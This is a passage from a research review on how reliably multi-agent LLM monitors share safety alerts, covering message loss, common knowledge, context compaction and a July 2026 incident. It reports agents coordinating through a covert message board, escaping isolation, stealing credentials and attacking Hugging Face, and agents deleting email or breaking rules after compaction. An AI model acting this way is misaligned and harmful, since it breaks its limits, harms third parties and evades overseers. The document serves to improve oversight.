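No published experiment appears to drop messages at random between language-model agents and measure whether they still agree, although a brief search of preprints could have missed one. The experiments above can show that agents fail even under easy conditions, but not how often monitors would agree on a network that loses one message in ten, or when a mistake has consequences beyond lost points in a game. Apart from Gao's, most also used small or older models, so their success rates are not estimates for the strongest current models.

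The closest study is *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), in which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues removed, delayed or altered messages at chosen steps of 100 tasks, such as administering a website or fixing software. Across more than 29,000 runs with three models, they measured whether the agents completed the task, not whether the agents agreed. Two of the three designs gave the evidence only one route to the agent that made the final decision, and the third added a second, direct route.

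In the website administration tasks, the designs with one route never succeeded when the message carrying the evidence was lost, while the design with two routes succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. In a comparison across several kinds of fault, adding the second route rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued less than 5%. The faults never affected the second route, so these figures show the value of an independent route, and two routes through the same failing server would have helped much less.

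Partly delivered messages were harder to notice than missing ones. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by partial messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none of those caused by evidence that did not arrive at all. If an alert reaches monitor 2 without the line that names the stolen credential, monitor 2 may acknowledge it as usual, and monitor 1 will then stop resending it. Monitor 2 should therefore check that the alert is complete before acknowledging it.

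*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering (2026)* describes a tool that can drop, delay or shorten messages between agents. Researchers could use it to test agreement under random message loss by counting how often all, some or none of the monitors act at each loss rate.

There also seems to be no agreement experiment in which the shared fact is a safety alert. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes close with a game in which one of each agent's options is unsafe, and only another agent can pay to find out which. That agent can then post an anonymous warning on a public board that never loses a message. An agent that pays also gives up the chance to earn 0.35 points on a task of its own.

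In Malenfant's main test, agents played in pairs, and looking for the danger could lose them points. Each model played 45 games at each deduction level. GPT-5.6 Sol looked 99% of the time when the deduction was 0.15 points, but only 4% of the time when it was 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 always looked when there was no deduction and looked 13% of the time at 0.40. Over the same range, the share of games in which both Opus agents made the best safe choice fell from 93% to zero.

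The game shows that an alert system can fail before anyone sends a warning, because an agent that never looks for the danger has nothing to report. If an operator rewards monitors for finishing their own work quickly and with few resources, they could end up never using the alert channel, even if it works perfectly. The game does not test whether agents know that others have read a warning.

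## Experiments on what language-model agents know, report and remember

A monitor that detects a theft has to track which other monitors know about it, put the right information in a short message, and remember the theft until the danger is over. Researchers have tested these skills separately, mostly with harmless tasks rather than alerts.

### Tracking what another agent knows

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested whether two copies of a model could choose the same word without communicating. Each copy played a person with a profession. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon chose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The prompts described what the players knew about each other, and the best choice depended on this knowledge.

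| Condition | Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Both | "stitches" | It suits both professions |
| Asymmetric | Only player 1 | "scalpel" | Player 2 has no reason to choose a word that suits a tailor |
| Zero Knowledge | Neither | "bicycle" | It depends on neither profession |

In the Asymmetric condition, player 1 is like a monitor that has an alert and knows that a second monitor does not. If the two must act alike, the first monitor has to choose what the second will choose without the alert.

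Fourteen models played 90 games each. The table shows how often both players made the expected choice. Two players choosing at random would do so 6% of the time.

| Model | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Zero Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Struggled unless the prompt asked it to consider what the other player knew |
| Most others | Below 50% | About 20% to 30% | About 10% to 30% with that prompt, almost never without it |

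Most failures in the Asymmetric condition came from player 1, who chose "fabric" or "stitches" as if player 2 had the same information. A monitor that made this mistake would act on an alert as if everyone had received it. In other games, the players described each other's knowledge correctly but still chose different words.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be exaggerated because it generated the word lists, so the expected choices may reflect its own associations. Most of its competitors were also small models, and there were only ten word lists. Each model played only with a copy of itself, so the scores don't measure how well a pool of different models would do.

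Models seem to use shared knowledge better when told who shares it. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), two copies of a model read the same stories before playing a clue-giving game. When the prompt identified the player who had read the same stories, stronger models used the stories to their advantage. Without this information, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro showed much sign of working out who else had read them. An alert should therefore list the agents it was sent to, although this doesn't prove that they all received it.

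### Three proposed signs of common knowledge

Tianqi Song, Botao Amber Hu and two colleagues proposed a way to measure approximate common knowledge among language-model agents. Their paper, "Who Knows Who Knows?", appeared in *ToM4AI 2026*, workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). The agents would explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and unlock a door together. They would have approximate common knowledge of the colour if three signs appeared within a short period:

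- Aligned beliefs: all agents agree about the colour and about what the others believe.
- Mutual acknowledgement: agents exchange statements such as "I know that you know" and confirm them.
- Stability: no agent changes its beliefs about the colour for at least three turns.

Song and colleagues planned to compare agents that chat freely, agents asked to state their own beliefs, and agents also asked to state and acknowledge what others believe. They expected the last group to do best, with at least 90% alignment. Their paper contains only expected results, and no run of the experiment seems to have been published.

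The three signs can all appear without common knowledge. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 exchange an alert and two acknowledgements over an unreliable channel, and all three messages arrive. Both monitors believe there was a theft, each has told the other that it knows the other knows, and their beliefs can stay the same for three turns. But as in the coordinated attack problem, they have reached only a finite level of knowledge, here E³φ. The agents could also agree on a wrong answer about the colour, which nobody can know because it is false.

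Common knowledge can also exist without the signs. The planned experiment puts every message in a transcript that all agents can see. If they all see each message as it appears, the message becomes common knowledge without any acknowledgement, as with the shared log. The signs would then measure how well the agents use common knowledge they already have from the transcript. Mutual acknowledgement is an especially weak sign in the last group, because the researchers count statements that the agents are instructed to make in the prompt.

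A better test would involve telling the agents that messages can get lost, hiding some messages, and recording when each agent tries to open the door. Song and colleagues leave unreliable communication to future work.

### When a probability is not enough

Monitors with little bandwidth might send only their estimated probability of danger. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) compared these probability reports with messages that contained facts. Each agent held private evidence, and the messages in each case had a combined limit of 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. The system withheld oversized messages instead of shortening them. Senders could see how many tokens each message would use, and the two main models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, never exceeded the limit in the main tests.

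In one task, three agents judged whether a machine was faulty. Each had a private sensor reading that was correct 70% of the time, and all saw the same inspection result. Probability reports are sufficient here because the readings are independent given the machine's true state. Odds are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault, and with n agents:

joint odds = product of the agents' odds ÷ (odds from the shared evidence)ⁿ⁻¹.

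Suppose the inspection indicates a fault and is correct 75% of the time, which gives odds of 3. If all three sensors also indicate a fault, each agent has odds of 7 and reports 87.5%. The joint odds are 7³/3² ≈ 38, or 97.4%. Without dividing by 3², the inspection would count three times and the result would be 99.7%. Monitors that read the same log and add up their confidence make this mistake.

Probability reports can also be useless. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. Each correctly gives a 50% chance of a match, whichever connector it sees. The two reports contain no information about the answer, but the agents could determine it by sharing the names of the connectors. Similarly, a monitor that reports a 50% chance that the pool has exceeded its export limit leaves out the number of records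 it has counted.

Chu and Shen measure predictions by log loss, which is 0 for a certain and correct answer and 0.693 for always answering 50%. The reporting loss is the increase in the lowest achievable loss when exact probabilities P replace the private evidence U:

reporting loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

Y is the answer, S is the shared evidence, and H is the uncertainty that remains. In the connector example, the reporting loss is the full 0.693. The table gives results for both Qwen models on the connector task with added capacity and temperature requirements.

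| Task | Loss with probability reports | Loss with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the machine faulty? | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| Does the product match the order? | 0.479 (44 of 60 correct) | 0.000 (60 of 60 correct) |

Both models calculated their own probabilities exactly in the second task, so the losses came from the form of the message. Across nine versions of another task, the larger model's measured penalty was within 0.020 of the theoretical reporting loss.

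### What fits into 64 tokens

In a third task, the right facts had to fit within a token limit. One agent had a manual with 16 or 64 error codes, and another knew which code had occurred. A final model then had to decide whether the machine needed service. The table shows the results with 64 tokens.

| Method | Correct, 9B model | Loss, 9B | Correct, 27B model | Loss, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability reports | 52 of 100 | 0.693 | 52 of 100 | 0.693 |
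| A program sends as many entries as fit | 74 | 0.615 | 74 | 0.484 |
| The model chooses entries without knowing the code | 66 | 0.740 | 69 | 0.535 |
| The agent with the code speaks first | 100 | 0.000 | 100 | 0.000 |

Once the agent with the manual knew the code, it could send the one relevant entry, and the exchange took 28 tokens. The full manual took 124 or 460 tokens in the ordinary format, so sending all of it worked just as well with a budget of 1,024 tokens.

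A compact code also fits a tight token budget. When a program wrote the manual in hexadecimal, which packs four yes-or-no entries into one character, even the 64-entry version needed at most 33 tokens. The larger model answered all 50 test cases correctly. With 1,024 entries, the manual still fitted within 256 tokens but was harder to read, and the model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until it had more room to reason.

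Asking first also depends on the agent remembering to ask. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than the fixed program. In Qwen3.5-9B's exchanges, when the code did not reach the final model, the final model usually guessed with complete certainty instead of answering 50%. A monitor that did this would make a confident mistake when a message was missing, and abstaining would be safer.

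The experiment never lost messages at random. If a channel randomly drops one message in ten, a question and its answer both arrive only 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a single message. A sender that already knows what the others need should therefore send the alert without waiting for a question. The alert can be a short statement of the facts, such as "Credential 4417 stolen, used by agent 52 at 03:00". Monitors can ask for the log lines afterwards.

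### Coordination through a common store

Agents can also pass on facts by leaving them where others will find them. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents arithmetic tasks and one shared store for intermediate results, but the prompts described the store as each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each had half the numbers for one calculation, so neither could solve it without the other's result.

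A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. Each side recorded digital fingerprints of its files before exchanging results, so that later changes would be detectable. The replication was not perfectly blind, because the original team produced most of its data after seeing early figures from a version with different wording.

The table shows the number of valid runs in which an agent read another agent's entry and the number in which both members of the pair submitted the correct answer.

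| Model | Read another's entry, original | Same, replication | Both correct, original | Same, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | Too few valid runs | 34 of 50 | Too few valid runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
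| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote down their own result, and the low scores do not mean that some refused to read. In 493 of the 501 runs where an agent saw another agent's entry in a list of the store's contents, an agent went on to read one. When the researchers put the missing results into the store beforehand, all four models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, found and used them in nearly every run.

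Agents also had to check the store at the right time. They listed its contents at the start, when it was still empty. The prompt told them to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, GPT-6 Astra's agents read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 runs instead of all 50, in both versions of the experiment. Some finished before their partner wrote its result, and others never looked again.

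In a control, each agent had a private store instead of the shared one. GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 and 47 out of 50 to zero, which confirmed that the information had travelled through the shared store. Its agents wrote down their results just as often as before, so they were probably keeping notes for themselves and not trying to communicate.

For monitors, these results support having a program write each alert to the store and show new entries to every monitor, because a model may not write an alert or check for one. The program should add new entries without replacing old ones. In one run, two agents saved different results under the same name, and the agent that had written 52 read back 77. It noticed the error, but a monitor whose alert was overwritten might not.

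Messages also disappeared between the model and the store. In the version with different wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote text before the command that the program expected. The program rejected these replies, which invalidated all 50 of the model's runs. An alert can be lost in the same way even on a perfect network, so the program that receives alerts should accept minor format errors or report them.

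Even GPT-6 Astra's successes did not require common knowledge, because each agent needed only its partner's number and could submit its answer without knowing whether the partner had read its own number.

### Instructions lost in compaction

An agent that works for hours fills its context window. Many systems then use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. The agent still knows a fact from that text only if the summary preserves it, as the formal account of forgetting showed.

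Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions perhaps occurred because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

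They then placed various instructions in long conversations, research sessions and tool-use records. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions on average, although GPT-5.4 mini kept up to 98% in one setting and as few as 7% in another. About 90% of instructions survived when the tool-use records were 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the records grew towards 100,000 tokens.

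In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents followed rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Seven models never broke the rules while the full text was in view. After one compaction into a summary, they broke them in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. In a comparison of five models, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary omitted it and never when the summary included it.

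The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. Chen tried each combination of three models 15 times and counted how often the agent broke a rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

An operator who tests the monitor but not its summariser could overestimate how safe the monitor is. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

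Compliance fell much more for company rules than for widely shared norms, such as not revealing somebody's social security number, which models often follow without being told. An alert about today's stolen credential is more like a company rule, because no model can have learned about it in training.

Losses can also accumulate. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in tests with three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, far more often than descriptions of what to build. Task scores can fail to reflect these losses. For models with very large context windows, scores barely changed when compaction happened earlier or later.

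*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a large drop in task performance after compaction. It used 200 tasks that models had solved in all three attempts before compaction. Afterwards, average accuracy was 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. The selection could explain some of this drop, since a model that usually solves a task may pass three times and then fail the fourth. But the drop is probably too large for that to be the only cause.

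Keeping instructions outside the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts instructions and adds them back after compaction, and it preserved over 90% of them. Chen copied the rule back unchanged each time, using about 47 tokens, and the agents then broke no rules in the main test. In a smaller test, rules also kept working when they were in the system message, a block of instructions that the software did not compact. The same rules often failed when they arrived as a user's instruction, a stored memory or a tool's output, and a monitor would probably receive an alert in one of these ways.

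Saving the full text to a file may not be enough. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that doing so did not consistently beat an ordinary summary. A monitor benefits only if it reads the file, and a monitor that has forgotten the alert may see no reason to. This is another reason to have a program copy open alerts back into the context.

None of these studies appears to have measured how often compaction removes a safety alert. An operator could test this by giving a monitor an alert, filling its context with ordinary log entries until compaction occurs, and then asking it which alerts are still open.

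## What happened to alerts in deployed systems

Companies publish little about what happens after their monitors raise an alert. The most detailed record is of an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had received several warnings about agents in the six weeks before the attack.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could all download software packages from a shared store, where agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes what OpenAI's staff saw and did.

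| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None mentioned |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about a program probing the network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
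| July 5 | Monitoring systems raised an alert after heavy agent traffic had made the store unavailable. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | No new warning | Tests resumed with a rebuilt store |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

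Before the restart, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its responders had found. By July 8, agents were using another method to leave messages in the rebuilt store and had reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

### Who knew about the message board

The alert of June 27 was correct and reached the right people. They worked out which test had caused it and learned that the agents were using a message board. The failure was therefore in judgement, and faster or more reliable messages would not have prevented it. OpenAI does not explain the advice to let the run continue. Perhaps the responders expected agents in a hacking test to probe networks, so the activity looked normal to them.

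Missing knowledge played a larger part in the restart on July 7. According to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" at that time to the leaders of incident response. At least two groups of staff had already seen the board, the team in May and the responders in June. Somebody knew, but not everyone who needed to, so in the notation used for monitors, Sφ held but Eφ did not. If the leaders had known, they could have asked before the restart whether agents could set up a new board in the rebuilt store.

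Telling the leaders might not have prevented the attack. The June responders knew about the board and still let the run continue, and the leaders might have made the same decision. "Not apparent" could also mean that the leaders had read about the board without seeing why it mattered. OpenAI had just learned that agents had taken control of an internal service, which was a strong reason for caution even without the board. Judgement therefore probably contributed to the restart too.

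The May observation is hard to classify because OpenAI does not say whether the team told the security staff, or investigated and decided nothing was wrong.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, because the outside researchers who reviewed the incident did not examine how staff had responded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the same account and describes warnings that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

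### The alert of July 19

OpenAI mentions no alert from its own monitoring during the attack on Hugging Face. The company already used language models to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly for agents that helped its staff write code. The July 19 alert concerned later activity, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own systems.

The security tool raised this alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI does not say how much of the delay went into investigating the alert and how much into deciding what to do.

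At first, nobody at OpenAI connected the alert with Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in and had come across the address of OpenAI's store in its own investigation.

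This was distributed knowledge. Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in, and OpenAI had evidence of what its agents had taken. They had to compare the two to establish that they were probably investigating the same incident. The companies had been in contact since July 17 but could not have compared the credentials then, because OpenAI had not yet found its evidence.

Stopping the agents also took longer than sending an order. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20. By July 23, staff reported they had shut down everything that used the family of research models behind the attack. On July 29, they found and shut down another version of the model that had been handling a small amount of traffic. For up to six days, anyone relying on the first report would have believed the shutdown was complete, much as with a silent false all-clear. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can find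 and halt all tests of a given type across the company.

### How warnings spread among the agents

The agents shared news much more effectively than the staff did. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

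Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Early on July 11, one agent announced that it had found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, mostly within a few hours.

The board worked like a shared log that agents checked repeatedly. No agent could be sure who had read a particular message, but this hardly slowed the attack because most of the work did not require agents to act at the same time.

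Some tasks needed coordination, and the agents developed their own words for it. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to halt an activity. They also named an "owner" for some shared resources. These conventions had mixed results.

- **A deadline that worked.** A shared file disappeared, and its owner did not respond. Another agent on the team had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent.
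- **A deadline that was too short.** One agent proposed a riskier action and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, heard nothing and proceeded.
- **An ignored HOLD.** One agent asked the others to leave a shared code repository alone, but later found that somebody had changed it. The job it had planned would have run the wrong program.

In the first two cases, the agents treated silence as consent. Silence is informative only if the others have had time to read the proposal and reply. Forty seconds was too short for agents that checked the board between other tasks, so the lack of a veto was almost no evidence that they agreed.

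The board did not verify who had written a message either. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had posted under another's name by mistake and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 of them had published keys and posted 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so the signature gave it no protection.

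### Whether any agent's objection spread

Warnings about dangers to the agents themselves did spread. One agent volunteered for an experiment that could crash it and promised to report the result, so silence would be good evidence that something had gone wrong. When no report came, other agents became concerned, and within about ten minutes they were telling everyone not to repeat the experiment. Wijk and colleagues found that agents became much more careful about such experiments afterwards.

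False warnings spread in the same way. One agent predicted, on little evidence, that the agents' software environments would soon reset in a wave, and urged others to prepare. Other agents soon disproved this. Another agent's mistaken forecast persuaded some to bring their plans forward.

Objections to the attack had far less effect. The clearest success was a veto of a single email. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent replied that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. But the first agent had asked for objections before acting, and the veto stopped only the email. The investigators describe no case in which an objection to the attack as a whole spread from one agent to others.

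A few agents limited their own actions. One decided to stay out because the activity was malicious. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One wrote in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

That remark suggests how doubts can remain private in a group. An agent could read the others' messages but not their reasoning. If many agents had doubts and few posted them, each would mostly have seen others taking part and could have thought that it alone had doubts, like the students who each think that only they know the instructor will be late. A public objection would have made one agent's doubts visible, but we can't tell from the investigation whether it would have changed any agent's behaviour. About 95% of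 the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model, so there was little reason to expect one copy to object to something the rest accepted.

None of the agents warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some concluded that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report. One agent that found a private key called for urgent containment, but it posted this to the message board. Operators who want agents to report danger should therefore give them a way to reach a person and tell them when to use it, although agents that were already willing to join an attack might not have used it.

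The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. The search could have missed rare objections. The broad pattern is more certain, because hundreds of agents visibly joined the attack.

Neither an alert at OpenAI nor an objection from an agent ended the attack. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

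### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing of its most advanced models, and changed what happens after an alert:

1. A monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions. If it finds something concerning, the system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. Those who receive the page can end the experiment.
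3. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers the page, software will end the test after a short time. OpenAI is still developing this step.

The third step requires staff to show that an alert is false before they let a run continue. On June 27, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The alert was not false, but even under the new rule staff might have called it a false alarm, because agents in a hacking test are expected to probe networks. OpenAI is therefore also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

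The rule could also have shortened the response on July 19. If the system had taken 30 minutes to page staff and they had used their full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning and does not say whether it also covers alerts from the security tool.

Until the fourth step is ready, the rule is not a complete default pause, because it applies only after staff have received a page. If the page gets lost or everyone is asleep, the agents continue. Automatic termination would close this gap because the software could stop the test without a message from anyone. It would have to run somewhere the agents cannot reach, because they obtained credentials for the security tool's sensors in July.

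When several teams are paged, each may assume that another will decide, which is a smaller version of the coordination problem. Any responder who receives a page can end the experiment, so one person who knows about the danger is enough, provided that person also knows they may act without waiting for the others. OpenAI says it will clarify who has the right to pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

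The last of these matters because the 30-minute rule covers only stopping. OpenAI had stopped using the compromised store on July 5, and the attack followed a restart on July 7. A rule could require staff to read every earlier alert about the same system before a restart. Whoever approved the July 7 restart would then have seen the responders' notes from June 27.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No outside group appears to have checked this. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but an earlier page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test. A stricter rule also causes more unnecessary pauses, and their number depends on the monitors' false alarm rate.

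### Alerts that customers receive

OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build with its models. *Misalignment monitoring*, a company guide for software developers, describes a system that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it takes a consequential action, such as deleting data. The system's capabilities depend on how the customer's software connects to the model.

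| How the customer's software sends requests | Monitored? | Can the system stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the Responses API, using a feature that lets OpenAI link successive requests | Yes | Yes |
| Through the Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | No, but it can send an alert |
| Through the Chat Completions API | No, although other safety checks apply | No |

An API lets programs send requests to the model. To stop a conversation, the system must recognise the next request as part of it. If the customer's software doesn't link each request to the previous one, the system may detect a danger in one request but be unable to tell which later requests come from the same agent. OpenAI can then only warn the customer.

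Customers who want these warnings must set up an address where OpenAI can send them. Each warning contains only an identification number, and the customer's software has to acknowledge it before fetching the details. The acknowledgement shows that the number arrived, not that anyone has read the warning. As in the retransmission protocol, the software should store the number before acknowledging it.

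The details in an alert may also be less informative than they seem. The reason for the alert can be missing. A field called "request_paused" can be true even though the agent has not stopped, because it means only that OpenAI has registered a block. Monitoring happens after the agent acts, so the agent may already have deleted data. OpenAI tells customers to compare alerts with their own records and warns that the alerts are not a complete history. A customer therefore can't treat the absence of alerts as proof that nothing went wrong, for the same reason that a verifier with missing evidence must abstain.

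A stop affects one conversation. If a customer runs 50 agents and OpenAI stops one, the customer's software is responsible, under the guide, for determining whether to pause the other 49. If the agents share a database, the customer would need to pass the alert on to the others, since they may be about to use records that the stopped agent has changed.

### How many alerts reach a person

Inside AI companies, people see only a tiny share of what monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) compiles figures that the companies have published. At OpenAI, between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 records of internal coding agents' work went on to further review. The figures for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cover more stages:

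| Stage at Anthropic | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| Agents produce | About 50 to 100 million |
| Monitors flag | About 100,000 |
| People review | About 50 |

The first row follows from the paper's estimate that monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. People then review about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. If they chose at random, a dangerous transcript that was flagged would have a 0.05% chance of reaching a person. But AI agents often review the flags first and select what people see, so whether a person sees the dangerous transcript depends almost entirely on how well the agents select.

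A low rate of human review can be acceptable, since nearly all flagged transcripts may be harmless and nobody could read 100,000 a week carefully. The risk is that a filter discards a real alert and nobody finds out. The people who could respond then know no more than if the monitor had missed it.

Published tests do not show how often this happens. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance institute GovAI, examined monitoring done after an agent has acted. To test their monitors, OpenAI and Anthropic create transcripts in which an agent does something harmful and count how many the monitors flag. Anthropic publishes the share flagged but not how many of the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence because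 employees may notice only the obvious cases.

A company's detection rate can be much higher than the share of attacks that lead to a response. If monitors flag 95% of test attacks, later filters keep half of those, and human reviewers escalate 80% of what they see, only 38% of the attacks lead to a response. The company could still truthfully report a detection rate of 95%. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' output that they monitor, the share of test attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection.

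These measures would cover some of the failures at OpenAI. The June 27 decision was a failure to escalate a true alert, which a test with human reviewers could reveal. In July, the leaders did not know about the board. That failure is harder to measure because it arose after staff had reviewed an alert. A company could test for it by planting a harmless warning sign with one team and, a week later, asking the people who approve restarts what they know about it.

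*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside a company and check whether flags reach the right reviewers quickly enough to prevent harm. Such checks go out of date as companies change their monitoring, and they can be expensive. The METR and Redwood investigation grew from two days on OpenAI's premises to six and used about $400,000 worth of computing, but it did not cover how alerts had travelled among the staff.

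## Calculating what a small monitor pool can guarantee

A pool of five monitors is small enough for an operator to work out how often each design would fail. Suppose again that monitor 1 has detected the stolen credential, and that the network drops each message independently with probability 10%, without notifying the sender. Most working networks lose far fewer messages, but a high rate makes the differences between designs easy to see.

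### Reaching every monitor

If monitor 1 sends the alert once to each of the other four, all four receive it with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If it sends r copies to each, a given monitor misses all r copies with probability 0.1ʳ, so all four receive the alert with probability (1 − 0.1ʳ)⁴.

The last column of the table uses the amounts from the game-theory example, in which a joint move to the backup prevents $10,000 of damage and a partial move costs $50,000. It assumes that a monitor moves its agents if and only if it has the alert.

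| Copies sent to each monitor | Probability that all four have the alert | Average value of the response per theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | −$10,634 |
| 2 | 0.961 | $7,636 |
| 3 | 0.996 | $9,760 |
| 4 | 0.9996 | $9,976 |

With a single broadcast, the operator would do better to ignore thefts. The third copy is worth over $2,000 per theft and the fourth only about $200.

Sending three copies of the alert to each of four monitors takes 12 messages. If monitor 1 instead resends the alert only when no acknowledgement arrives, and tries at most three times, delivery is just as reliable and the monitors exchange 9.3 messages on average, including acknowledgements. This takes longer because monitor 1 has to wait before each new attempt. Without a limit on attempts, it would also keep sending to a monitor that had crashed. *A decision-theoretic approach to reliable message delivery* compares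 protocols by their costs and finds that, if the recipient crashes before acknowledging, a sender does better with heartbeats, which are regular messages that show a member is still running.

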